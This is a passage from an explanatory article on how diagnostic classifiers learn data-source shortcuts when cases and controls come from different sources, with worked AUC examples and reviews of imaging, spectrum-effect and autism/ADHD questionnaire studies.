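The AUC is now 0.48 × 0.88 + 0.32 × 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.17 + 0.08 × 0.07 = 0.602, lower than the 0.65 from using the symptom alone. The whole loss comes from the two middle rows, because the model ranks people with a blank field and no symptom above people with the symptom and a completed field, who are three times as likely to have the disorder.

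The damage is greater when the model has to make decisions. The natural threshold is a probability of 0.5. Both rows with a blank field are above it and both rows with a completed field are below it, so the model flags everyone with a blank field and nobody else, whether or not they have the symptom.

| | Study: cases | Study: controls | Clinic: with the disorder | Clinic: without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
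| Model flags | 240 | 30 | 80 | 720 |
| Model clears | 60 | 270 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Share correct | Sensitivity: 80% | Specificity: 90% | Sensitivity: 80% | Specificity: 20% |

Of the 800 patients the model flags at the clinic, 80 (10%) have the disorder. Of the 200 it clears, 20 (also 10%) have it. A flag therefore gives the staff no information. If they instead selected everyone with symptom A, they would select 330 people, including 60 of the 100 who have the disorder.

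Sensitivity stays at 80% because cases come from hospital files both in the study and at the clinic. Only specificity changes, because people without the disorder came from the online survey in the study but come from hospital files at the clinic. If the team put the model on a website, specificity would stay at 90% and sensitivity would fall to 10%, because people with the disorder would fill in the online form like everyone else.

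Adjusting the model to the clinic's 10% prevalence helps a little. The top row then gets a probability of 64% and the second row 34%, so the model flags only people who have both the symptom and a blank field. It flags 264 people, including 48 of the 100 patients with the disorder. The flagged people are as likely to have the disorder as people selected by the symptom alone. But the model misses 12 patients who have both the disorder and the symptom, only because somebody wrote down their occupation.

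### One data set, three possible clinics

The calculation at the clinic depends on knowing that blanks come from the source. The team does not know this, because it has only the 600 records and at least three different situations could have produced them.

| What explains the 600 records | Symptom A in hospital controls | Field B blank in hospital controls | AUC in the study | AUC at the clinic |
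|---|---|---|---|---|
| A depends on the disorder, B on the source | 30% | 80% | 0.889 | 0.602 |
| Both depend on the disorder | 30% | 10% | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Both depend on the source | 60% | 80% | 0.889 | 0.500 |

The second row could be true if the disorder often makes people lose their jobs, so they leave the occupation field blank. The third could be true if doctors at this hospital ask everyone about symptom A and record even mild forms of it. The hospital cases have the same records in all three situations, and so do the online controls. Any algorithm would therefore return the same model in each situation and could not determine which one is real. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the percentages that all three share. Records from hospital patients without the disorder would show which situation is real.

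*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. Some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and others shift with the label by an amount that can vary between environments. If the shift is the same in every environment, the stable features are impossible to identify, whatever the sample size. The proof assumes linear relations and normally distributed noise. The practical implication is that a team gains little from repeating its study in ten cities if it takes cases from hospital files and controls from the same kind of survey each time.

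Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments on pictures of handwritten digits whose colour was associated with the label. When the association was equally strong in all the training environments, ordinary training reached 54% accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst. When the association varied widely between environments, that accuracy rose to 76%. A training method designed to ignore clues like colour improved from 61% to 84%, so it too depended on varied data.

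Laboratory biologists meet the same problem when they process two groups of samples in separate batches. In *Meffil*, Min, Hemani and colleagues (2018) compared chemical marks on DNA in umbilical cord blood and in blood from adolescents. When both sets of samples came from the same study, they found 14 differences among roughly 485,000 positions on the genome. When the cord blood came from another study, they found 38,950, including only seven of the original 14. The software had already adjusted for technical variation. Min and colleagues describe this complete overlap of batch and group as common in opportunistic research, where a laboratory adds cases after collecting data on controls.

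*Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* (2014) describes a starker contrast. In one sample, the researchers put DNA from 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men on separate chips and found 94,191 apparent differences between the groups, even after a standard batch correction. In a second sample of the same size, they spread both groups across the chips and found none. The two samples contained different men, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* (2008) had already stated that such corrections require every batch to contain samples from every group.

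### Why the usual checks find nothing wrong

Careful developers test a model on records they kept out of training, usually a random fifth or so of the data. For the hypothetical clinic, that means 60 cases from the hospital files and 60 controls from the survey. Field B is blank in about 80% of these cases and 10% of these controls, just as in the training data, so the model should again have an AUC of about 0.889. That estimate is correct for new records from the same two sources, but the clinic's patients are not a mix of hospital cases and survey controls.

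Cross-validation repeats this test on different parts of the data. It is good at exposing chance patterns in the training records, because these disappear in the records held back. The association between blanks and the diagnosis appears in every part because it is not due to chance. Ten similar results from tenfold cross-validation would probably increase the team's confidence, though all ten contain the same error. The team cannot hold back a whole source instead, because without the hospital files it would have no cases left for training.

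Regularization, which penalizes large weights in a model to limit how much it fits noise, can make the error worse. In the example, logistic regression gives the symptom a weight of 1.25 and the blank field a weight of 3.58, the natural logarithms of their odds ratios, 3.5 and 36. The lasso, a popular form of regularization, reduces weights to zero as the penalty grows, and here it would drop the symptom first. The remaining model uses only the blank field and has an AUC of 0.85 in the study and 0.50 at the clinic. Developers often choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which does not prevent this error because it also favours the blank field.

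Collecting more records from the same sources makes the team more certain of the wrong estimate. With 300 controls, the 95% margin of error around a measured specificity of 90% is about 3.4 percentage points. With 30,000, it is about 0.3 points, but specificity at the clinic is still 20%.

Adding cases from other sources can reduce accuracy. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 breast screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, 149 of which were suspicious. A model trained on most of these exams reached an AUC of 0.737 on the ones held back. The team then added abnormal mammograms from a Chinese archive and an archive of digitized films to the training data, while all normal exams still came from the Canadian programme. On the same test exams, the AUC fell to 0.644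 with the Chinese images, 0.640 with the digitized films and 0.620 with both.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues had prepared all the images in the same way, but a classifier could still identify which of the three collections an image came from, with an average AUC of 0.9998. They conclude that the extra cases shifted the model toward detecting the source of an image.

One of the team's own results is hard to reconcile with this. When they also added outside cases to the test set, the AUC was still only about 0.65, although a model that treated the look of an outside archive as a sign of cancer should have caught those cases easily. Another possible cause is the training procedure, which always included 20 abnormal images in each batch of 80. Only about 100 abnormal Canadian exams were available for training, so outside images probably made up most of those 20. Accuracy clearly fell, but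 the team has not shown that recognition of the source caused the drop.

### Breast MRI with each class from a different archive

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) deliberately built a training set with complete nesting. They took MRI slices with a tumour from a Duke University collection of 922 women with invasive breast cancer, and slices without a tumour from fastMRI, a collection released mainly for research on image reconstruction. They trained two neural networks on these slices and tested them on a third collection, MAMA-MIA. They then repeated the training with a mixed set, in which both Duke and fastMRI supplied slices with and without tumours.

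The table gives their accuracy and sensitivity. These figures and the published precision determine the specificities and imply that half of the test slices contained a tumour.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class from one source | WaveViT-Small | 0.505 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Each class from one source | EfficientNet-B3 | 0.527 | 0.995 | 0.06 |
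| Classes mixed across sources | WaveViT-Small | 0.846 | 0.965 | 0.73 |
| Classes mixed across sources | EfficientNet-B3 | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.78 |

With nested training data, both networks classified nearly every test slice as a tumour. This is a more extreme form of the pattern in the clinic example, with high sensitivity and almost no specificity. The networks had probably learned to classify any image unlike those in fastMRI as a tumour, and the test images did not look like fastMRI images.

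Dadrast and Usefi kept the networks and the training procedure the same, but mixing the sources changed more than the link between source and label. All the women in MAMA-MIA have breast cancer, so its tumour-free slices come from elsewhere in the breasts of cancer patients. The nested training data had no such slices, because its tumour-free slices came from fastMRI patients without a lesion. The mixed data included 3,080 tumour-free slices from cancer patients in Duke, and 2,416 of these went into training. Some of the improvement may come from training the networks on negative examples like those in MAMA-MIA.

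Those Duke slices may also have introduced a new shortcut. Dadrast and Usefi picked them from parts of the scan away from the tumour, and they chose the tumour-free test slices in a similar way. Such slices may lie near the edge of the breast more often than slices with a tumour. A network could then do well on both collections by recognizing a slice's position, though nobody has tested whether these networks did.

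The other changes were smaller. If the nested set used all the available slices, mixing increased the total by about a quarter and reduced the ratio of tumour to tumour-free slices from 3.0 to 2.6. Mixing also left much of the original problem in place. In the mixed training data, 89% of the Duke slices showed a tumour, compared with 38% of the fastMRI slices. Guessing "tumour" for every Duke slice and "no tumour" for every fastMRI slice would have been right 80% of the time.

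The test set may not be fully independent either. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*, report that 291 of the 1,506 cases in MAMA-MIA come from the Duke collection. Dadrast and Usefi kept only scans that showed both breasts, and Duke supplied 291 of the 465 such scans. They call the test set independent and do not mention removing the Duke cases. One of their headings suggests that they may have used only cases from the I-SPY2 clinical trial, which would rule out overlap. If Duke patients remained, some women could have been in both the training and the test data, which would make the results after mixing look too good.

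The collapse under complete nesting is still convincing, because none of these problems would make a network call almost everything a tumour. The gain from mixing is much less certain, because an accuracy of 0.85 or 0.89 per slice does not measure how well a team would do if it changed only the link between source and label.

### Earlier evidence from chest X-rays

The problem became well known during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, many teams trained neural networks to recognize the disease on chest X-rays, often taking the COVID-19 images from one collection and the comparison images from another. Some used comparison images of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate those groups by lung size.

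In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues tested this with adult images and tried to remove the obvious clues. They cropped each image to the lungs, which cut off most letters and arrows, and used patients with other kinds of pneumonia as controls. In one experiment, all COVID-19 training images came from a German hospital and all pneumonia training images came from the US National Institutes of Health. The network had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from these two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources.

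The perfect score comes from only 30 test images, so it is not very precise. The second figure comes from more than 900 images and is worse than chance. When images came from unfamiliar sources, what the network had learned about the German and American images usually led it to score a COVID-19 image lower than a pneumonia image.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues then took both classes from the same regional health system in Valencia, Spain, where one team had prepared all the images. The AUC was 0.96 on sources used in training and 0.63 on new ones. Using more similar sources helped, but cases and controls still came from separate collections that covered different periods. The COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and the pneumonia images from one.

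The team also tried to repair the first network by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, an American collection. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Valencia images and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert images. However, the new images in each class again came from a single source, so the network could have reached these figures by learning what each source's images look like. Ben Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it learned anything medically relevant.

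The preprint of this study, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, shows how few teams would have noticed if their model had learned the source. It lists 15 earlier results. Eight were measured on a random split of the same data, five by cross-validation with all sources mixed, and one on the training data itself. Only one was measured on a source the model had not seen, and its specificity was 40%.

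DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and they tested explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models, including logistic regression, lost just as much, so the networks' complexity did not cause the loss. The loss also remained when the researchers counted test images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that different case definitions caused it. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, modern image models pretrained on large collections need fewer examples and perform better overall, but they still learn shortcuts.

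### Plausible features

Developers often answer such doubts by showing which features their model relies on. DeGrave and colleagues mapped the areas of each X-ray that most affected the score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Others highlighted the edge of the image, the diaphragm, or the small letter that marks the left or right side of the body. A reader who saw only a few of the lung maps would have found them reassuring.

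The team then swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, far more than after swaps of random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the network used the markers. It may also have used the lungs, since other tests suggested that networks can learn genuine signs of the disease from the same images. A model can use the disease and the source at once, as the model in the clinic example does.

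Questionnaires are harder to check because their features have medical names. In the clinic example, shuffling field B among the records lowers the AUC from 0.889 to 0.576, while shuffling symptom A lowers it only to 0.850. The team would see that a blank occupation field is the most important feature and would probably become suspicious. But suppose field B records tiredness instead. Hospital nurses ask every patient about it and note the slightest complaint, while the online form asks only about severe exhaustion. If the percentages are the same as before, the model and its ranking of features are the same too. Tiredness is a believable symptom of almost any disease, so few doctors would object to its being ranked first.

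The Japanese schizophrenia study may be a real case of a classifier learning the source instead of the disease. The model's most important feature was sleep medication, and the study's entry rules probably inflated its importance.

Source differences can also be spread across many features, so that none stands out. Suppose a questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions unrelated to the disorder, and 60% of hospital patients answer yes to each, compared with 40% of online respondents. One such question separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.60. If the answers are independent, the number of yes answers across all ten gives an AUC of 0.81. A ranking of features by importance would show ten ordinary questions with equally modest weights. At the clinic, where everyone comes from the same source, their combined AUC would be 0.50.

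## Why ill cases and healthy controls inflate accuracy even when measured alike

Suppose the hypothetical team removes every difference in paperwork by having its 300 patients and 300 healthy people fill in the same online form in the same week, with no blanks allowed. The model can no longer identify patients by their hospital files, but the spectrum effect will probably still inflate its accuracy, because it is tested only on telling ill people from healthy people. Doctors at the clinic have to tell one illness from another, which is harder. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that a study with too narrow a range of ill and healthy people can misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

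### Being ill and having a particular illness

The source ratio compares hospital patients who do not have the disorder with online controls. These two groups differ in health as well as in how their records came about, so the ratio splits again:

source ratio = illness ratio × recording ratio

illness ratio = p(x | other illness, hospital) / p(x | healthy, hospital)

recording ratio = p(x | healthy, hospital) / p(x | healthy, online)

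In most studies, the middle group of healthy people whom the hospital recruited and recorded like its patients is hypothetical. If all participants are recruited in comparable ways and answer the same form, the recording ratio is 1, but the illness ratio doesn't change.

Suppose 80% of people with the disorder have pain, as do 80% of the other people referred to the clinic and 10% of healthy people. Symptom A is as common as in the earlier example. Pain then has the same percentages as the blank field did in that example, so the AUC is again 0.889 in the study and 0.602 at the clinic.

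On a public website, the model that relies on blanks would detect only 10% of people with the disorder, while the model that relies on pain would still detect 80% of them and correctly clear 90% of healthy visitors. Pain is a real sign of the disorder, but it does not help distinguish the disorder from the other complaints that bring people to the clinic.

The choice of controls changes only the measured accuracy of a fixed test, such as a blood test with a set threshold. For a classifier trained on those controls, it also changes the weights. Logistic regression would give pain almost three times the weight of symptom A if the controls were healthy people, but no weight if they were referred patients.

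The severity of the cases also affects measured accuracy. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease that depends on whether an underlying trait, such as blood sugar, is above a threshold. The test measures the trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the threshold. With 20% of people diseased, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the trait followed a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when people fell into two well-separated groups. A study that takes cases from a hospital and controls from the community could produce the second pattern, because it leaves out many people near the threshold.

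They also give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, the first study's figures imply that 78% of those who test positive have one, and the second study's figures imply 50%. The controls in the first study were hospital patients, but their orthopaedic problems did not resemble a throat infection. Hospital controls help only if they have complaints that would make a doctor consider the test.

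### One gate or two

The terms single-gate and two-gate come from Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Epidemiologists had long used "case-control study" for research into causes, in which they look back from a disease to an earlier exposure. A diagnostic study has no such interval, because researchers check whether a test result matches a disease present at the same time. A gate is a set of entry criteria, and in a single-gate study the main criterion is usually a complaint that raises suspicion of the disease. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools*, a supplement to a review of cancer tests, sets out four versions.

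| Design | Who enters | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Single-gate, classic | People with the same suspicious complaint | The test, then the diagnosis |
| Single-gate, reversed flow | People with the same suspicious complaint | The diagnosis, then the test |
| Two-gate, healthy controls | People with the disease, and healthy people chosen by other criteria | Usually the diagnosis |
| Two-gate, alternative diagnosis | People with the disease, and people with another illness that often causes similar symptoms | Usually the diagnosis |

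In that review, more than three quarters of the studies with healthy controls took them from a separate population. The controls rarely underwent the examination that confirmed the disease in the cases.

Readers can't always rely on study design labels. In *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*, Olsen, Zhelev and colleagues (2019) examined 17 sets of guidance from NICE, the British body that advises on medical tests, and the evidence reports behind them. They found 53 different labels for study designs. One report defined a single-gate study as one that recruits only patients with the disease, although such a study could not measure specificity.

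### The diagnostic odds ratio

Researchers who compare designs across many tests need a single number for accuracy, and they usually take the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). It is the odds that the test flags a diseased person, divided by the odds that it flags a non-diseased one:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a DOR of (0.90/0.10) × (0.90/0.10) = 81.

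Researchers measure the influence of a design feature with the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the average diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of studies that have the feature divided by that of studies of the same test that lack it. A value of 3 means that the feature goes with a DOR three times as high, but the difference in accuracy is smaller than it sounds. If a test has equal sensitivity and specificity, lowering its DOR from 81 to 27 reduces both from 0.90 to about 0.84.

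The ratio does not reveal every bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that it can stay close to 1 when a bias raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

### How much the choice of controls adds

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) analysed 184 studies that evaluated 218 diagnostic tests. Studies that used a diseased group and a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

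Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses and separated two kinds of two-group design. The ratio was 4.9 (interval 0.6 to 37.3) for studies of severe cases and healthy controls, and 1.1 (interval 0.4 to 3.4) for other case-control designs, which avoided the extremes. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a test that scored 0.90 on both measures in a study with the corresponding feature.

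| Controls in the study | Relative DOR | Corrected sensitivity and specificity, if equal | Corrected specificity, if sensitivity stays at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control group (1999) | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 0.84 (0.81 to 0.86) | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.82) |
| Healthy, with severe cases (2006) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 0.80 (0.60 to 0.92) | 0.65 (0.19 to 0.94) |
| Other case-control designs (2006) | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.93) | 0.89 (0.73 to 0.96) |

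The 4.9 estimate rests on five studies in two meta-analyses, and its confidence interval includes no inflation, although people often quote it as well established. Inflation was severe in the meta-analysis of a blood test for certain bacterial infections but much smaller in the one on CAGE, a short questionnaire about alcohol problems. The 3.0 estimate is more precise, but it combines healthy controls with controls who had other illnesses, so it may understate the effect of healthy controls alone.

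The hypothetical clinic's study would have two other features that Rutjes and colleagues linked to a higher DOR. The DOR was 1.6 times as high (interval 1.1 to 2.2) in studies that collected data after the tests were done, and 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1) in studies that did not enroll patients consecutively. The evidence for these two effects is firmer than for healthy controls, because more than 100 studies had each feature.

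Choosing people by their diagnosis does not in itself inflate accuracy. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) used data from 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. The researchers repeatedly sampled cases and controls from this group, with one to four controls per case, and the estimates of accuracy were very similar to those from the full group. The controls, like the cases, were all patients with a suspected clot.

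Later research mostly supports an effect, but its size is still unsettled. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect measured accuracy. In *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses* (2012), Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues looked at 95 meta-analyses. Those that mixed designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy as those limited to clinically relevant patients (3.07, interval 1.16 to 8.11). The similarity to the 1999 figure is a coincidence, because that figure measures how much the DOR rose.

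Results for individual tests vary widely. In *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, case-control studies of one type of antibody test had a pooled sensitivity of 93.1% and specificity of 99.3%, against 83.2% and 96.1% in the other studies, roughly a 16-fold difference in the DOR. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports no material change after excluding four studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease. Only five studies remained, so the estimate is imprecise, but the result is plausible because Xpert detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria, which patients with other back problems should not have either.

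*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* recently found the opposite pattern in models that detect dying bone in the hip. The pooled diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies with diseased controls. Different teams built these models on different images, so the gap does not show that diseased controls make the task easier, only that a comparison between studies can hide the spectrum effect or even reverse it.

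*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist, leaving out most case-control studies. For all seven signs and symptoms, sensitivity was 3 to 30 percentage points higher before referral, contrary to the textbook expectation that it rises after referral because the disease is more advanced. Across all 13 tests, there was no general pattern. If accuracy shifts this unpredictably between two groups of real patients, no standard correction, such as dividing by 3, will convert a two-gate result based on healthy volunteers into one for a clinic.

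### An immunodeficiency questionnaire and an ADHD classifier

In the earlier Hannover study, researchers changed the controls but kept the questionnaire the same. *Patient's Experience in Pediatric Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* describes its 36 questions for parents about the time before a child's diagnosis. The researchers first compared 64 children with an inherited immune deficiency to 35 healthy children. They then added 27 children in hospital with other diseases, including severe bronchitis, cystic fibrosis, leukaemia and brain tumours, and trained and tested the classifiers again.

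*Training a machine learning classifier to identify ADHD* (Mikolas, Vahid and colleagues, 2022) used a single-gate design, meaning that cases and controls came from the same group of patients. These were children and adolescents whom a hospital outpatient unit in Dresden had assessed for suspected ADHD between 2015 and 2020. After a full assessment, 153 had the diagnosis and 139 did not. About a third of those without ADHD had an adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, and another third had no diagnosis.

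| Comparison group | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunodeficiency: 35 healthy children | 63/64 (98%) | 34/35 (97%) | 2,142 |
| Immunodeficiency: the same 35 and 27 children with other diseases | 61/64 (95%) | 52/62 (84%) | 106 |
| ADHD: 139 children with suspected ADHD who did not have it | 67% | 65% | 3.8 |

The first DOR is very unstable, because one more error in either group would roughly halve it. The fall in specificity is easier to interpret. The Hannover team did not publish separate results for the 27 sick children, but if the classifiers still got 34 of the 35 healthy children right, they misclassified nine of the 27. Specificity would be 67% among the sick children, compared with the published 84% for the mixed group. Adding more healthy children would have raised the published figure without making the tool more useful to a doctor.

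Even the sick children were probably easy to distinguish from those with immune deficiencies. A paediatrician who suspects an immune deficiency usually sees a child with one infection after another. Severe bronchitis and cystic fibrosis fit that description, but a brain tumour does not. One of the most informative questions in the second comparison was whether the child was constantly in ill health, and parents of children with many chronic diseases would answer yes. Recruitment also differed slightly between the groups, since some families of children with immune deficiencies answered online through a patient association.

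The Dresden classifier used 30 features, including ratings by parents and teachers, attention tests and intelligence scores. It classified 66.1% of the children correctly, compared with the 52.4% that would have been correct if every child had been labelled as having ADHD. Mikolas and colleagues cite earlier studies that compared children with ADHD with typically developing children and reached accuracies from 62%, which is lower than Dresden's, to 89.5%. These studies used other data, some of it from brain scans, so the gap between the best of them and Dresden cannot all be due to the controls.

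Parents' ratings of hyperactivity, used alone, gave an accuracy of 51.4%, no better than chance. The best single feature, sex, gave 57.6%. Hyperactivity is part of the definition of ADHD, so these ratings should be among the strongest features for distinguishing children with ADHD from typically developing children. But in Dresden, doctors had suspected ADHD in every child, and many of the children without it had probably come because of similar behaviour.

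The Dresden figures may even be slightly too high. The ratings and attention tests were part of the diagnostic assessment, so the specialists who made the diagnoses had probably seen much of the data the classifier used.

### The case for two gates, and its limits

Two-gate studies are cheaper because they need fewer participants. If 10% of the hypothetical clinic's patients have the disorder, a single-gate study must enrol about 3,000 people to find 300 cases. A two-gate study needs 300 cases from the archive and 300 controls. For a rare disease, a single-gate study may be impractical for a team that does not yet know whether its idea works.

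Rutjes and colleagues write in their 2005 article that spectrum effects may be an advantage early in the investigation of a test, but that studies of its overall clinical performance should closely resemble a single-gate study. A test that cannot tell severely ill patients from healthy people is unlikely to separate them from patients with similar complaints, so a cheap two-gate study can rule out a poor test before anyone pays for an expensive single-gate study. The Hannover team similarly presented its questionnaire as a proof of concept and called for a prospective trial.

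The argument works best when a team uses the study to decide whether to stop developing a test, since a good result then leads only to a harder trial. A poor result is usually informative, but it can still mislead. For example, a normal level of calprotectin, a stool marker of inflammation, helps doctors tell irritable bowel syndrome from inflammatory bowel disease. Healthy people also have normal levels, so a study comparing patients with irritable bowel syndrome to healthy controls would wrongly reject the marker.

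An early study is useful because bad tests fail it, but this also requires researchers to measure both groups in the same way. Complete nesting, where all cases come from hospital files and all controls from an online survey, breaks this condition. A model with no information about the disease can then pass by recognizing the source. A high score therefore does not show even that the model can tell ill people from healthy ones, as it would in a two-gate study with identical measurement.

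A low score is also less informative. If bad sleep affects 60% of cases and 30% of healthy people, but doctors again record only half of it in the cases, it will show up in 30% of both groups. The team would discard the symptom as useless, although it is twice as common in people with the disease.

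## How much accuracy was lost in questionnaire and audio studies

Under complete nesting, nobody can calculate how much of a model's accuracy is due to the source. Two research groups could at least estimate it because each of their sources included people with both labels. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82 in the group distinguishing autism from ADHD, and from 0.85 to 0.62 in the group detecting COVID-19 from sound recordings. The two drops have different causes, and neither simply measures the source's contribution.

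### Autism and ADHD in a research archive and an online survey

The autism work began with archived score sheets that Duda and colleagues analysed in 2016. Parents had filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale, a 65-question form that measures the strength of a child's autistic traits. Just five questions separated the 2,775 people with autism from the 150 with ADHD, with an AUC of 0.965. The five questions cover the flow of conversation, changes in routine, playing with other children, getting along with them, and eye contact.

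The team acknowledged a weakness in the archive. Its data came from autism research projects, and most of the children with ADHD were siblings of autistic participants. In early 2016 the team therefore ran its own survey, reaching parents through email lists, support groups and Facebook. In about six weeks, 1,693 parents answered the 15 questions that had ranked highest in the archive. Of their children, 248 had only an autism diagnosis and 174 had only an ADHD diagnosis.

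The group published its results in 2017.

| Training data | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Archive | 0.96 |
| Archive | Survey | 0.82 |
| Archive and survey mixed | Archive and survey mixed | 0.89 |

Only the middle row is an external validation. Every record in the first row came from the archive, so a model could not have scored well there by telling archive records from survey records. The fall from 0.96 to 0.82 therefore can't be the accuracy that the model had gained by recognizing the source.

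Comparing the answers suggests a better explanation. Parents of autistic children answered almost all 15 questions much the same way in the archive and the survey. Parents of children with ADHD answered all 15 differently, and their answers in the archive were milder and varied less. The models trained on the archive had therefore learned to separate autistic children from a group with unusually few autistic traits, and the children with ADHD in the survey were harder to tell apart from autistic children.

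The team suggested two possible reasons. The archive's children with ADHD were siblings of autistic children, and their parents had probably completed the full form in person with a professional present, whereas parents in the survey answered 15 questions online. The second reason is less convincing, since a change of format should have shifted the answers about autistic children too. The first fits the pattern well because the autism projects had classed these siblings as unaffected, which would have excluded children with ADHD whose autistic traits were strong enough for an autism diagnosis as well. Parents may also have compared these siblings with an autistic brother or sister and judged their difficulties mild, although nobody has tested this.

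Errors in the labels could have widened the gap. Parents reported the diagnoses in the survey, and some children diagnosed only with ADHD may also have had undiagnosed autism. Missed autism is less likely in a family that already belonged to an autism study.

More recent data suggest that the archive's ADHD group was the unusual one. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the current version of the Social Responsiveness Scale and a standard ADHD rating scale. Children with many ADHD symptoms therefore also tend to score high on the autism form, as they did in the survey.

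Most of the fall from 0.96 to 0.82 is probably a spectrum effect caused by the archive's easy comparison group. If the archive-trained models had done worse on the survey only because their training data contained no survey answers, models trained on the survey should have done clearly better. But for three of the five algorithms, training and testing on the survey gave the lowest AUC of any combination tried, lower even than training on the archive and testing on the survey. The survey-trained models had only about 211 records to learn from, which may explain some of this.

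### What the mixed test measured

For the third row of the table, the team pooled the archive and the survey, split the pool in half at random, trained on one half and tested on the other, and repeated this 50 times. The resulting AUC of 0.89 isn't clear evidence of a recovery from 0.82, because the two figures come from different test sets and the mixed one contains many of the easy archive comparisons.

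The AUC is an average over pairs, each made up of one autistic child and one child with ADHD. The team used all 324 children with ADHD and drew 462 of the 3,023 autistic children to keep the groups similar in size. If it drew them at random, about 92% of them came from the archive. The pairs then break down as follows:

| Autistic child from | Child with ADHD from | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
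| Archive | Survey | 49% |
| Archive | Archive | 43% |
| Survey | Survey | 4% |
| Survey | Archive | 4% |

The group wanted to offer its questionnaire to parents online, and only the third row applies to that use. If the model had done no better than chance on those pairs, the overall AUC would have been only about 0.015 lower.

Mixing the data sets also created an association between source and label that neither had on its own. Labeling every archive record autism and every survey record ADHD would correctly classify 92% of the autistic children and 54% of those with ADHD, for an AUC of 0.73. The model probably gained little from this association, because its only inputs were the 15 answers, and autistic children's answers were so similar in the two sources that they gave little indication of where a record came from. With a questionnaire whose answers differed more obviously between sources,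 the gain could have been large.

The team concluded that mixing produced an algorithm that generalizes well to unseen data. The test records were new to the model, but they came from the same two sources as the training records. Testing whether mixing had helped the model with people recruited in some other way would require a third source.

Later authors have quoted the figures without these distinctions. *Multiclass classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* (2024) describes the 0.89 as a result on survey data. *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection* (2026), a systematic review, still lists the AUC of 0.965 from the archive.

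A comparison within one hospital gives some idea of the accuracy to expect when everyone is recruited the same way. *Use of sensory processing information in the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder* (2025) tested a different parent questionnaire, about how children respond to sights, sounds and touch, at an Australian community hospital. The questionnaire separated autism from ADHD with an AUC of 0.82. The match with the survey result is partly luck, because with only 58 children the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.95.

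### COVID-19 recordings from two recruitment routes

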